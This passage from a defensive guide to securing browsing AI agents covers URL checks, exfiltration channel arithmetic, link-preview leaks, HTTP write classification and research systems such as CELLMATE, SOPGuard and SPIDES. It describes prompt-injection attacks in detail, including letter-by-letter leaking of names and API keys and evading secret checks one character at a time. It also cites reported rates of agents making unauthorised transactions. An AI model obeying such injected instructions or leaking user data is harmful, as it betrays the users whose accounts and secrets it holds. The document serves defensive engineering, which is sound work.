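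OpenAI's newer rule compares the complete address with an index of public pages. A crawler builds the index by scanning the web as a search engine does, without access to anyone's conversations or accounts. The agent can open an address automatically if the crawler has recorded that exact address. An address that contains the office's invoice total will almost certainly not match, since it did not exist until the agent wrote it. If an address doesn't match, ChatGPT either looks for another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation.

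OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) calls this mechanism Safe Url and says it applies to page visits and bookmarks in Atlas, among other uses. OpenAI claims only that the check prevents quiet leaks through the address itself. The check does not make the pages trustworthy or stop their instructions from reaching the model. It works poorly for account pages, because addresses containing an order number or a basket reference are not public. It therefore suits an agent like the review reader better than the ordering agent.

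In *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, on Embrace The Red, Rehberger considers the check described in OpenAI's technical paper a significant improvement but doubts that every OpenAI product will apply it. An earlier version was missing from ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps. He also points out, as the paper does, that an attacker can still leak data by using one indexed page for each letter of the alphabet.

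### Claude's web_fetch rule and its flaw

Few deployers can run their own crawler. Anthropic's web_fetch tool, with which Claude reads web pages without operating a browser, achieves a similar effect by checking addresses against the conversation. Under the rule in Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude can fetch an address only if it has already appeared in one of these places:

- a message from the user;
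- a result from a tool that the developer's own program runs;
- a result from an earlier web search or web fetch.

Claude cannot fetch an address that appears only in its own output, so a prompt injection cannot make it add the user's data to an attacker's address and then open that address. However, this protection depends on what the host program puts in a user message. If the program pastes in an email or a web page, every link in that text becomes fetchable, as Willison noted when the tool came out.

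In 2026 Ayush Paul found that allowing Claude to open links from earlier fetch results was enough to leak data. He built a site that posed as a coffee shop's, with a notice that AI assistants had to authenticate by giving their user's name. To do so, they had to browse user profiles letter by letter, beginning with links such as `/a` and `/b`. Each page Claude opened had links for every possible next letter, so Claude could spell out the name without composing an address. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. His server showed the notice only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude's fetching tool, which made the attack harder to spot.

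Anthropic paid no bounty, saying it had already found the problem internally. By July 2026 it had fixed it by stopping web_fetch from following links in pages the tool had fetched, according to Willison's account of the Claude chat product.

Developers who use the tool through Anthropic's API should not assume that the same fix protects them. Anthropic's *網頁擷取工具*, a later Chinese edition of the documentation, still lists earlier fetch results as a permitted source by default. It also describes a setting, `url_sources`, that can exclude them. The following configuration accepts addresses only from the user and from web searches:

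```json
{
  "type": "web_fetch_20260318",
  "name": "web_fetch",
  "max_uses": 5,
  "url_sources": {
    "client_tool_results": { "type": "none" },
    "server_tool_results": {
      "type": "only",
      "tools": [{ "type": "tool_reference", "name": "web_search" }]
    }
  }
}
```

The request must also include the web search tool. The line about client tool results matters if the host program returns page text through its own tools, since links in that text would otherwise qualify. With this configuration, Claude can no longer follow a link from one page to the next. If a shop's page links to a review, Claude has to search for the review to reach it. The setting covers only web_fetch, so a browser that the host program controls needs its own rules.

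### How much a choice of addresses can reveal

An agent can leak data to an attacker even if it opens addresses only exactly as it received them. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes such an attack on ChatGPT, which at the time refused to add anything to an address it had received. The attacker sent the victim an email containing a ready-made address for each letter and digit, and one for a space. When the user later asked ChatGPT to do something with their inbox, it read the email, found the private text that the attacker wanted and opened the addresses that spelled it. Radware reported the attack on September 26, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on December 16. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, the fix restricts links from emails but still allows some, including those in a well-known public index.

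The amount of data such an attack can carry is easy to calculate. If the agent chooses one of N addresses, the attacker can distinguish N messages, so each fetch carries log₂ N bits. A sequence of k fetches can distinguish Nᵏ messages. A six-digit code, such as a one-time login code, has 10⁶ possible values, which is log₂ 10⁶ ≈ 19.9 bits. The attacker needs the smallest whole number k for which Nᵏ is at least 10⁶:

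- With 10 addresses, each fetch carries 3.32 bits, and 19.9 / 3.32 gives six fetches.
- With 26 addresses, each fetch carries 4.70 bits. The division gives 4.24, so the attacker needs five.

If the host program refuses to fetch any address twice, the first fetch has N possibilities, the second N − 1, and so on. With 10 addresses, seven fetches allow 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 604,800 sequences, too few to give each of a million codes its own sequence. An eighth fetch raises the number to 1,814,400, which is enough.

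| Addresses available | Bits per fetch, repeats allowed | Fetches for a six-digit code | Fetches if no address may repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.32 | 6 | 8 |
| 26 | 4.70 | 5 | 5 |
| 36 | 5.17 | 4 | 4 |
| 2,000 | 10.97 | 2 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.93 | 1 | 1 |

The rule against repeats adds two fetches to the attack when there are 10 addresses, and none in the other rows. A public index limits the attacker to pages that the crawler has recorded, but Embrace The Red points out that a larger website or blog probably has 36 indexed pages already, and an attacker could extend the vocabulary to thousands. If the crawler had recorded a million numbered pages on one site, a single visit would reveal the code.

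The leak can also be quick. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Why AI Agent’s Memory Becomes Attacker’s Data Goldmine* (2026) reproduced the letter-by-letter attack with 37 links on each page, one for each letter and digit and one for a hyphen. The test agent took one or two seconds per character to spell out an API key, a secret string that gives a program access to an account. At that rate, a 40-character key would take about a minute. The lab had configured its agent to follow instructions on web pages and complete verification steps, so the test confirms that the channel works but gives little evidence of how often a well-trained model would comply.

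The attacker also has to learn which addresses the agent opened. A site's owner can easily see this in the site's logs, but an outsider normally cannot read them. In the office's price lookup at Supplier B, if the catalogue contains 10,000 products, each barcode carries 13.3 bits, so two lookups could encode a six-digit code. Only Supplier B would receive those lookups, so the stranger who planted the stapler review could not read the code without access to Supplier B's logs.

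### Remedies and what they cost

If the host program caches pages, a second request for the same address returns the stored copy and never reaches the attacker's server. An agent that tried to send 558812 with one address per digit would deliver only 5, 8, 1 and 2. The attacker can avoid this by providing a separate address for each digit in each position, 60 in all for a six-digit code. The agent can then send the code in six fetches without repeating an address, and the requests can arrive in any order. Radware used numbered addresses of this kind to preserve the order of characters. Ayush Paul's site did not need repeats either, since every page led to new addresses.

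Caching can also give the agent old information. Classmethod's *The story about how Claude's Web Fetch tool* describes how Claude kept reporting outdated limits from Slack's documentation, probably because web_fetch had returned a cached copy. An old price or stock level could lead the office to choose the wrong supplier. Developers can switch the cache off in Anthropic's API to get the current page, but this also brings back the repeated requests that caching avoids.

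Never fetching the same address twice has the same weakness against numbered addresses, and it disrupts normal tasks more. The ordering agent has to return to the basket after adding each product, and it may need to reload a product page to check whether an item is still in stock. The rule makes more sense for a tool that only reads articles.

A request budget limits how much data can leak under any encoding, because k fetches from N addresses can carry only about k × log₂ N bits. The budget has to be small to protect a short secret. With 10 addresses, five fetches reveal five digits of a six-digit code, and the attacker may be able to try all 10 possibilities for the last. Anthropic's `max_uses` setting has no default limit and resets with each turn of the conversation, so a deployer who wants a limit for the whole task has to count the fetches in the host program. A small budget will also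 stop long research jobs halfway, since they may legitimately need dozens of pages. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that Willison (2026) describes, also limits network requests that could carry sensitive data out of ChatGPT.

A budget is still needed even when outgoing addresses are searched for secrets. Web_fetch, for example, refuses an address that appears to contain a password or API key unless the developer or user supplied that credential. But an agent can get past this check by sending a key one character at a time, because no single address then contains anything recognisable.

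The most reliable remedy is to keep private data away from any agent that can visit the open web. An agent cannot leak the contents of an invoice it has never received, however many addresses the attacker provides. The office's review reader therefore has no accounts and receives only barcodes. If hijacked, it could reveal which products the office is considering, but little else about the office.

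This separation takes extra programming time and makes the reader less useful. For example, the reader cannot check whether a toner cartridge fits the printer on last year's invoice unless the deployer gives it the printer's model number. If an agent needs both private data and the open web, the deployer can combine a rule on exact addresses with a budget, but should still expect a determined attacker to get a few characters out.

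### Link previews

Data in an address can escape even if the agent never opens it. Slack, Telegram and other messaging apps fetch links in messages so that they can show a title and a thumbnail. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* explains how an attacker can use this:

1. An injection gets the agent to include a link in its reply, with private data in the address.
2. The agent sends the reply to its own user through the messaging app.
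3. The app requests the address to build a preview, and the attacker's server records the data. The user has not clicked anything.

The allowlist does not help, because the request comes from the messaging service, not the agent's browser. PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, a widely used personal agent, was exposed in this way when it used Telegram with the default settings. Setting `linkPreview` to `false` in OpenClaw's Telegram configuration stopped the leak. For Slack, a program can set `unfurl_links` and `unfurl_media` to `false` when it posts a message, according to Rehberger in Willison's *21st August 2024* (2024). The user loses the thumbnails, and a link can still leak the data it contains if somebody clicks it.

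Images in email create the same problem. Willison reports that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval, and that those messages could contain images from outside servers. When the user opened a message, the mail program requested the image, and the outside server received whatever the agent had written into the image's address. That could include a OneDrive link that lets anyone who has it download a whole file without logging in.

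In the office-supplies deployment, the host program should write the order confirmations sent to the office manager. It can fill a plain-text template with the product, price and order number from its own records, and send it with previews turned off. If the manager wants a link to the order, the host program can build one from Supplier A's fixed address and the order number, after checking that the number contains only digits. Any comment the model adds should be sent as plain text without links or images.

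## Recognising which browser actions write to a site

Destination rules allow the injected toner order and the new delivery address because both go to Supplier A. The host program must distinguish such external writes from actions that only read before it can hold the writes for approval.

The host program can look for a write in the model's tool call, the page element the call acts on, or the HTTP request the browser then sends to the site. The tool's name is little help, because the same click tool can open a menu or delete an account.

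### Tool calls and page elements

The tool call is the easiest to inspect, because the host program already has it, but it contains very little. In the agent that Vardanyan describes, a typing call consists of the text and a number that refers to an element on the page. Other agents click on screen coordinates. Meng and colleagues note that a rule about the point (246, 1023) would be meaningless, because what is there depends on the site, its current state and the screen resolution. Rules on tool calls can ban clicking and typing altogether, which suits an agent that only reads, but they cannot distinguish running a search from placing an order.

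The page element gives more information, since a button labelled "Delete account" describes its effect. *WebGuard* (2025) gives a model the proposed action and the page's accessibility tree, a structured description of buttons, links and fields that browsers build for screen readers. The model then rates how serious the change would be. Adding an item to a cart, logging out and changing the language all rate as low. *AC4A* (2026) uses a configuration file that maps page elements to permissions, and it covers delete buttons with a dark box if the agent has no write permission.

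An element check can run before the click, and the label gives a person something readable to approve. The check depends on the label, though, and Vardanyan found unlabelled buttons even in well-known form builders. If a model judges the element, a prompt injection on the page can also reach that model.

An attacker can also exploit the delay between the check and the click. The page shows a harmless button, the host program approves the click, and a script then swaps in a different button. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use attack, and Meng and colleagues cite a 2025 advisory about one against Operator. In a branch steering attack, the page presents misleading controls so that the agent takes a valid action the user did not want. Someone who can only post a review at Supplier A usually cannot change the site's buttons, so both attacks matter more on sites the attacker runs.

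### The request behind the click

To change something on a site, the browser has to send data to the site's server, nearly always as an HTTP request. Opening a menu sends either nothing or a request for the menu's contents, while deleting an account sends a request to delete it, whether the agent clicked a button, pressed Enter or followed a link. In an example from Meng and colleagues, a POST request to `https://gitlab.com/-/user_settings/ssh_keys` adds an SSH key, which is a login credential, to the user's account on the code-hosting site GitLab. A rule about that request is clear, and the host program can enforce it after the click but before the request leaves the browser.

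The check has to run somewhere it can inspect the whole request, such as a browser extension, the browser's debugging interface, a modified browser or a proxy that decrypts traffic.

Each request includes a method, a word that indicates its purpose. Fielding (2022), in *HTTP Semantics*, the current web standard, calls a method safe if it is essentially read-only, so that the client neither asks for nor expects a change on the server. These are the methods a deployer is likely to meet:

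| Method | Purpose | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| GET | Retrieve a page or file | Yes |
| HEAD | Retrieve information about a page without its content | Yes |
| OPTIONS | Find out what the server supports at an address | Yes |
| QUERY | Run a search whose details are in the request body | Yes |
| POST | Submit data for the site to process in its own way | No |
| PUT | Create or replace what is at an address | No |
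| PATCH | Change part of it | No |
| DELETE | Remove it | No |

According to the standard, distinguishing safe from unsafe methods lets a browser restrict the automated use of unsafe ones while handling content that may be untrustworthy. This reason fits browsing agents well. IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Method Registry* (2014) is the official list of methods and marks each as safe or unsafe, so a deployer can copy the classification from there.

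A rule that checks only for the HTTP method DELETE would miss most deletions. According to *Fetch Me If You Can* (2026), ordinary web forms can send only GET and POST, and every other way of moving to a new page uses GET. Other methods come from scripts running in the page. Account-deletion forms and order forms therefore both normally send a POST.

The simplest usable rule treats safe methods as reads and all others as writes.

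### Where the simple rule goes wrong

**Some GET requests change data on the site.** Content-editing software often puts the action in the address, as in `page?do=delete`, and an older shop might remove an item from the basket when the browser opens `/basket?remove=4411`. The HTTP standard requires site owners to block such actions when they are requested with a safe method such as GET, but the host program cannot count on every owner to comply. This is the most dangerous exception, because the rule treats these requests as reads and allows them, so an injection only has to get the agent to follow a link. Under the standard, a GET request is still safe if it has only minor side effects, such as adding a line to the server's log or charging an advertiser for a click.

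**POST requests that only search.** A GET request has to carry its search terms in the address, where they can exceed length limits and leak into access logs (InfoQ, 2026), so many sites send searches by POST. Some send every read and write as a POST to one address, and only the body distinguishes them. Treating these reads as writes causes no damage, but it interrupts people with needless approval requests, and they may start approving without reading. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) defined QUERY in June for such searches. Sites will take time to adopt it, and a method list copied before June will classify QUERY as a write.

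**WebSocket messages.** The rule treats the GET request that usually opens a WebSocket as a read and allows it. The messages that follow have no method or address, and their format is often private to the site. A chat site can use them to post a public message without any further HTTP request. The host program can refuse WebSockets even to a permitted shop, but live features such as stock counters may then stop working. Alternatively, the deployer can permit a WebSocket after checking what the site uses it for.

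Many sites save drafts during typing, before anyone presses a button. Rehberger's attack on Operator depended on a page that did this, and an honest form can do it to protect the user from losing work. A check that waits for a click on "Submit" comes too late, because the server already has the text. A check on requests catches each save but can overwhelm the person approving them. A form with eight fields that saves after each one would produce eight prompts before the agent reached the button. If a trial shows that only the account's owner can read the drafts, the deployer can permit requests to the draft address and hold the final submission for approval.

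### CELLMATE's agent sitemap

All four exceptions arise because a request's method alone does not show what the request does on a particular site. Meng and colleagues' system, CELLMATE, adds this information through an agent sitemap, a list that maps a site's requests to named actions. They expect each site's developers to write the list and publish it at a standard address on the site, much as they now write documentation for programmers.

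An entry contains the method, an address pattern and, where needed, a pattern for the body. It also has a name and a description in ordinary language. This is a simplified version of their entry for placing an order on Amazon:

```json
{
  "semantic_action": "PlaceOrder",
  "method": "POST",
  "url": "https://www.amazon.com/checkout/p/*/spc/place-order*",
  "args": {
    "totalAmount": "number, read from the order summary on the checkout page"
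  }
}
```

A second list contains policies, each of which allows one or more named actions, denies them or allows them on a condition. The site's developers can write these too, as can a company's administrator. When several policies cover the same action, it must be clear which one permits least, so Meng and colleagues require the policies to form a partial order by the actions they allow. For example, a policy for viewing the cart ranks below one for viewing and changing it.

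When the user gives the agent a task, a language model first identifies the sites that the task mentions, then picks the smallest sufficient set of policies for each, filling in values such as a spending limit. The model receives only the user's task and the policy descriptions, so an injection on a web page cannot influence its choice. If the task is too vague, such as "follow the commands on website.com", CELLMATE grants nothing. Otherwise it shows the chosen policies and values to the user, who can correct them before confirming. Once confirmed, the policies and values stay fixed until the user changes them.

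A Chrome extension enforces the chosen policies. It intercepts each HTTP request in the agent's browser session and looks it up in a table compiled from the sitemap and those policies. The agent does not need to be modified, because the extension does not depend on how the agent chose its click.

### An Amazon order from task to decision

Suppose the user asks the agent to view their Amazon cart and check out if the total is under $50. The selector names `amazon.com` and picks two policies, one for viewing the cart and one for placing an order up to a maximum of $50. The extension then treats Amazon's requests as follows:

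| Request to `www.amazon.com` | Named action | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| GET `/gp/cart/view.html` | ViewCart | Allow |
| POST `/cart` | UpdateCart | Refuse, because the selector chose no policy for it |
| POST `/checkout/p/.../spc/place-order` | PlaceOrder | Allow if the total is at most $50 |

If the cart comes to $46.80, the order goes through these steps:

1. The agent opens the checkout page. A script belonging to the extension reads the total from the order summary, and the extension stores it.
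2. The agent clicks the order button, and the browser prepares a POST request.
3. The extension matches the method and address to PlaceOrder and finds that the action has a condition.
4. It compares the stored total with the limit. Since 46.80 ≤ 50, it lets the request through.

At a total of $63.80, the extension would cancel the request in step 4, regardless of any instructions the agent had read in a product review. An order of exactly $50.00 would pass, although the user said "under $50", because the policy permits totals up to and including the maximum. A second order of the same size would also pass unless the policy limits the number of orders.

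The extension has to store the total in step 1 because the browser discards the checkout page before it sends the order. But if the agent raises a quantity and immediately orders, the extension may compare an old total with the limit. Amazon disables its order button until the new total appears, but other shops may not. Meng and colleagues therefore put a small program between the agent and the browser to slow down rapid changes.

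Reading the total from the page is also error-prone. Their Amazon entry takes the fourth line of the order summary as the total, so an extra discount line could make the extension read the wrong number. They recommend that developers attach a permanent label to the total. A deployer who cannot change the shop's page should have the host program refuse the order if it finds no number or more than one candidate.

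### What the tests measured

To test enforcement, Meng and colleagues used GitLab tasks from WASP, a set of prompt injection tests for browsing agents. WASP's own attacks were too weak for this. When the researchers replicated them, the attacks succeeded less than 17% of the time against OpenAI's o1 and less than 7% against the other models. The researchers therefore assumed that the attacker controlled the agent completely. They wrote 12 scripts, one for each of WASP's attack goals on GitLab, which carried out the harmful steps directly in the browser. The goals included stealing access tokens, deleting a project and adding the attacker as a collaborator.

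The user's task was to comment on an issue or upvote it. The selector correctly chose the policies for reading and writing issues, and the extension blocked all 12 attacks. This is good evidence that the enforcement code works even when the model has failed entirely, but it does not show how many real attacks CELLMATE would stop, because every attack's goal required an action that the chosen policies excluded. The researchers left out WASP's Reddit attacks, most of which post harmful text through the ordinary comment function.

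They tested policy selection separately on 209 tasks for shopping, travel and code-hosting sites. They took the tasks from an existing collection and rewrote them to be clear and realistic, for instance by adding price limits. Two researchers independently labelled the smallest sufficient set of policies for each task and settled their disagreements. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 chose exactly that set in 94.4% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of site. In one error, a model gave an agent permission to add an item to a shopping cart when the user had asked to add it to a wishlist.

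The models did worse at filling in values. On the 32 shopping tasks that needed a value, they got both the policies and the values right 81% to 97% of the time. Leaving out a quantity was a common mistake. Newer models may do better, but vague requests from real users would probably lower the scores, so the confirmation screen is worth keeping. An agent with a fixed job does not need automatic selection, because its deployer can write the policy once by hand.

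The extension slowed browsing slightly. In 30 trials on GitLab, 11 automated navigation steps took an average of 13.93 seconds without CELLMATE, 14.94 seconds with a sitemap of 100 entries and 16.02 seconds with 300 entries. The increase of 7.25% to 15%, or about 0.1 to 0.2 seconds per step, is small compared with the time a model takes to choose its next action.

The team also wrote a real sitemap for GitLab by hand, with 51 entries for operations on projects. They worked from the routes in GitLab's source code, which connect each address to the function that handles it. The sitemap covers only part of the site, since GitLab documents about 190 programming interfaces. Outsiders usually cannot read a shop's source code, so they would have to work from the requests they observe.

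### What CELLMATE leaves open

CELLMATE's largest practical weakness is needing a sitemap for every site. Ten months after CELLMATE appeared, *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) reports that websites rarely publish one. The paper's system, COBRA, also accepts a sitemap that someone else has generated if the user has reviewed it. If any part of an approved sitemap changes, even a description, COBRA withholds the new version until the user approves it. For sites without an approved sitemap, COBRA checks only the host name.

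An incomplete sitemap is harder to notice. If a shop adds a button that shares the basket with other customers and nobody adds it to the sitemap, CELLMATE leaves the model's own resistance to injection as the only protection, which Meng and colleagues call the status quo. CELLMATE also doesn't check WebSocket messages.

Finally, CELLMATE does not track what influenced a permitted request. If the policy allows comments on GitLab issues, an injection can still control what a comment says and make it include private data from another page. COBRA has the same limit, because a fixed rule on requests cannot express a requirement about the meaning of free text. *SPIDES* (2026) applies information-flow control to this problem, labelling data by its source and permitted readers and checking those labels before an action runs.

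### A default for sites without a sitemap

A deployer can still check requests on a site that publishes no sitemap. The host program first looks for an entry that the deployer has written. If it finds none, it treats any WebSocket or unsafe method as a write:

```python
SAFE_METHODS = {"GET", "HEAD", "OPTIONS", "QUERY"}

def classify(request, entries):
    entry = entries.match(request.method, request.url, request.body)
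    if entry:
        return entry.kind          # "read" or "write"
    if request.is_websocket:
        return "write"
    if request.method in SAFE_METHODS:
        return "read"
    return "write"
```

Any method missing from the list counts as a write, so an omission causes an unnecessary prompt at worst. To write the entries, the deployer can do the agent's job once by hand while the browser's developer tools record every request. The recording will show which POST requests only search and which links change the basket. Each entry should match one exact path, because a broad pattern such as `/api/*` marked as a read would let through any write that shares the prefix.

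The two kinds of entry fail differently when the shop changes its addresses. If a POST search moves, its entry stops matching and the search counts as a write again, which is only an inconvenience. If a GET request that removes items moves, it counts as a read and nobody gets a warning. For a site where the agent is logged in, the deployer can prevent this by permitting only the GET addresses that the job needs, such as search results, product pages and the basket. The agent then stops whenever the shop changes those addresses, until someone updates the list.

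The table applies the default to five actions the ordering agent could take at Supplier A. The addresses are examples and would differ at other shops.

| Action | Request | Default result | Result with the deployer's entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a product page | GET `/product/8812` | Read | Read |
| Search for toner | POST `/search` | Write | Read |
| Remove an item from the basket | GET `/basket?remove=4411` | Read | Write |
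| Place an order | POST `/checkout/place-order` | Write | Write, with the total attached |
| Change the delivery address | POST `/account/address` | Write | Write |

The default classifies three of the five actions correctly. It treats the search as a write, so approval requests would interrupt the office manager several times a day. It also treats the basket link as a read, so a prompt injection could remove paper from an order unnoticed. One entry corrects each mistake.

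The host program also needs the classification when a connection fails. Fielding warns against automatically repeating a request such as a POST unless the client can tell that repeating it is harmless or that the first attempt had no effect. If the connection drops while Supplier A is processing an order, repeating the request could buy the same toner twice, so the host program should check the order history before trying again.

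The injected order for forty toner cartridges uses the same method and address as a routine order for two boxes of paper, so both count as writes. They differ in the products, quantity and total, which the host program has to read and show to whoever approves or rejects the order.

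## Deciding when a write needs a person's approval

Once the host program recognises a write, it must send it, refuse it or hold it for a person's approval. A rule that holds too few writes lets the injected order for forty toner cartridges through, but so does a rule that holds too many, because the office manager learns to click "Approve" without looking.

A host program can hold an action for approval because it is a write, because the site or action is on a fixed list, because a model classifies the action as important, or because untrusted data influenced it. Most deployments will need to combine these criteria.

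### Every write

Holding every write for approval requires no judgement beyond the classification the host program already makes, so there is no further decision for an injection to influence. The drawback is the number of prompts. Suppose the agent orders six products for the office, which takes six searches, six additions to the basket and one order. If the shop's search uses POST, the default classification treats all 13 requests as writes. The deployer can reduce this to seven prompts by listing the search page as a read, and only the last prompt concerns spending money.

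The rule suits an agent that rarely writes, such as one that files a single report each week. It also suits the first days of any deployment, because the approval prompts show the deployer which writes the job involves.

### A fixed list of sites or actions

Chrome's list of sensitive sites includes ones for banking and personal medical information, according to Parker, and the user has to agree before the agent opens any of them. Operator was stricter about certain high-risk sites, such as email, where the user had to watch the agent work.

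Anyone who can read such a list can predict when the agent will ask for approval, and no text on a page can change that. But the agent asks before it enters a listed site, so someone who lets it into their bank to read a balance isn't asked again when it proposes a transfer. A list of banks and clinics would also leave out Supplier A, even though the office's account there has a stored card.

For an agent with a fixed job, a list of actions works better. The deployer has already written entries for Supplier A's order and address requests and can mark each one as needing approval. On a site with a sitemap, CELLMATE's named actions could be marked the same way. Either kind of list goes out of date when the shop adds a feature, so the host program should hold or refuse any write that is not on the list.

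### A model's judgement

The maker of a general assistant cannot list every consequential button on the web, so a model has to recognise them. Parker writes that Chrome's agent "will try to pause" before it completes a purchase, makes a payment, sends a message or takes another consequential action. It then gets the user's permission or asks the user to take the last step. The agent may miss some of these actions, because the check depends on models whose accuracy Google is still working to improve.

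Such checks can miss actions that need approval. In May 2025 OpenAI reported that Operator, by then running on the o3 model, had a confirmation rate of 94% on a test set, up from 92% for the previous model. The o3 version asked about every financial transaction in the set. If an agent misses 6% of consequential actions at random, the chance that at least one of 20 goes ahead without a question is 1 − 0.94²⁰, or about 71%. An attacker can raise that chance by choosing actions that the agent tends not to ask about, as Rehberger did when he had Operator type an email address instead of pressing a button.

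OpenAI gives its deployed agents a confirmation policy, a set of written instructions on when to pause for approval. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often models failed with and without the policy, but not how often they asked for approval. OpenAI designed the workplace tasks in these tests to provoke mistakes, for example through ambiguous instructions, so ordinary tasks should produce fewer failures. With the policy, the rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's rate of data exfiltration barely changed, at 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. A model told to ask for approval can still act without it, which a gate in the host program would prevent.

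Chrome's User Alignment Critic reviews each action the planner proposes, and a variant of it vets new origins. The critic can veto an action and give the planner feedback for a new plan. After repeated failures, the planner can hand control back to the user.

The critic sees only metadata about the action, which protects it from injections but also limits what it can detect. Suppose the office asks for toner, and an injected review causes the planner to raise the quantity from 2 to 40. If the metadata shows only that the agent is about to press "Place order" at Supplier A, the action fits the user's goal. The critic could flag the quantity only if the metadata included it, and Parker does not list the fields. A deployer who builds a critic can have the host program itself read the order and give the critic the products, quantities and total.

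It is worth interrupting a person for approval when the user's wishes are unclear, because a reviewer model can be less reliable in those cases. OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots, have a reviewer model that can block certain commands. In a deliberately difficult test, OpenAI found that the reviewer was slightly worse at catching disallowed actions when the user's authorisation was ambiguous.

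### What influenced the action

With information-flow control, whether a write needs approval depends on what led to it, which the host program tracks by carrying labels forward as the agent works. An order based only on the office manager's request can go ahead, but the same order needs approval if the agent has first read a stranger's review. Three recent systems apply this idea to browsing agents in different ways.

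**SOPGuard** asks when data is about to cross from one origin to another. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, built it into BrowserOS, an open-source browser with a built-in agent. It works as follows:

1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text along with the page's origin.
2. When the agent produces something new, such as a summary, SOPGuard asks the agent which stored items it used, and gives the new text all of their origins.
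3. When the agent is about to type text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's origins with the page's.
4. If any of them differ, it blocks the typing and shows the user a pop-up with the buttons "Approve" and "Deny".

Step 2 prevents many false alarms. If SOPGuard attached every origin the agent had visited to each write, one visit to Supplier B would make it ask for approval of everything the agent later typed at Supplier A. The agent's own answers were accurate in tests with GPT-5.4 or o3 and two to ten origins. The overlap between the predicted and true sets of origins averaged at least 0.955, where 1 is a perfect match. However, those tests used ordinary processing tasks. A hijacked agent might leave out an origin, and SOPGuard would then not ask for approval on account of that origin.

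On the researchers' own benchmark, SOPGuard reduced the rate of unauthorised transfers between origins to 0.00 and increased running time by 2.07% to 5.79%. It would not stop the toner order, because the review and the order form are both on Supplier A's site and so share an origin.

**Untrusted content masking (UCM)** hides strangers' text from the agent. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, 2026) replace each untrusted part of a page with a placeholder such as "review". To learn something about the hidden text, the agent questions a quarantined model, an isolated second model that can read it. The agent must also choose the form of the answer: true or false, a number, a date, or one item from a fixed set. The quarantined model can answer "true" to "Does this review mention jamming?", but it can't pass on an instruction such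 as "order forty toner cartridges". The office's review reader works on the same principle, since it can return only a score and a count.

Some tasks require the agent to read free text, such as finding out which feature a bug report requests. The agent can declare such a task unsolvable, and the quarantined model may then extract the words. The user decides whether the agent can read them, which means approving the agent's input rather than its actions.

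On ten purpose-built websites, agents with UCM completed about as many tasks as agents without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. None of the strengthened prompt injections the researchers tried succeeded. UCM is weaker against false data, because an attacker whose text the quarantined model reads can make it answer "true" when the right answer is "false", and the agent may then act on the wrong item. Nikolić and colleagues limit the damage by sending each hidden element to the quarantined model separately, so one planted review cannot change the answers about the others.

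### SPIDES's labels and policies

*SPIDES*, from October 2026, combines masking with approvals. Each piece of content has a label with two parts:

- **Integrity** is either Trusted or Untrusted. A shop's own price is Trusted if the shop can vouch for it, and a customer's review is Untrusted.
- **Readers** are the parties who may receive the content. The set can include the user and any number of web origins. Public content may go to all of them.

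The user keeps a list of trusted origins, and the operators of those sites label the elements of their pages. An element without a label takes the label of the nearest labelled element that contains it, or counts as Trusted and Public if there is none. The system treats all content on other sites as Untrusted and Public, regardless of those sites' own labels. It assumes that the user has accounts only on trusted origins.

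The agent's context, meaning everything the model has received so far, has a label too. It starts as Trusted and Public and can only become stricter. SPIDES hides any part of a page that would make this label stricter and gives the model a variable such as `[var_1]` instead. The agent can have a quarantined model process the hidden value without learning the result, or it can reveal the value. Revealing Untrusted text makes the whole context Untrusted, and revealing private text limits the context's readers to those who may also read that text.

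Before the agent uses a tool, SPIDES applies one or both of these policies:

- **Trusted action** holds if neither the context nor the tool's input contains anything Untrusted.
- **Permitted flow** holds if the target origin may read everything that could be in the message. In symbols, the target must belong to R_context ∩ R_input, where R_context is the set of readers for the context and R_input is the set for any variables in the tool's input.

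Which policy applies depends on the tool and the site it acts on:

| Browser tools | Rule |
|---|---|
| Reading the page, switching tabs, checking the browser's logs | Always allow |
| Opening an address, clicking, pressing a key or submitting text, on a trusted origin | Trusted action must hold |
| The same tools on an untrusted origin | Either policy must hold |
| Filling in a form, choosing an option or typing without submitting, on any origin | Either policy must hold |
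| Running code in the browser | Always block |

If the required policy fails, SPIDES asks the user. The second row is strict because a click on a trusted site may use the account there. The agent has no account to misuse on an untrusted site, so SPIDES checks only whether data might leak. It also treats typing as sending, which covers pages like Rehberger's that transmit text without a button press.

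Suppose Supplier A labelled its stapler page in this way. The example follows one in *SPIDES*.

| Part of the page | Label | What the agent first receives |
|---|---|---|
| "Heavy-duty stapler, $14.50" | Trusted, Public | The text |
| A customer review containing the toner injection | Untrusted, Public | `[var_1]` |
| "Saved card ending 4471" | Trusted, readable by the user and Supplier A | `[var_2]` |

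The agent's next steps could go like this:

1. It adds one stapler to the basket. The context is still Trusted, so the click goes ahead without a prompt.
2. It reveals `[var_2]` to check which card the shop will charge. The context's readers shrink to the user and Supplier A, but its integrity is still Trusted. If the agent placed the order now, SPIDES would not ask.
3. It reveals `[var_1]` to find out whether the stapler jams, and the context becomes Untrusted. When it follows the injection and tries to add forty toner cartridges, trusted action fails and SPIDES asks the user.
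4. If the injection instead tells it to type the card details into `price-match.example`, trusted action fails again. Permitted flow fails too, because that origin is not among the readers, so SPIDES asks.

After step 3, every click at Supplier A needs approval, even one that only opens another product page. The agent can avoid this by leaving the review hidden and having the quarantined model summarise it for the user.

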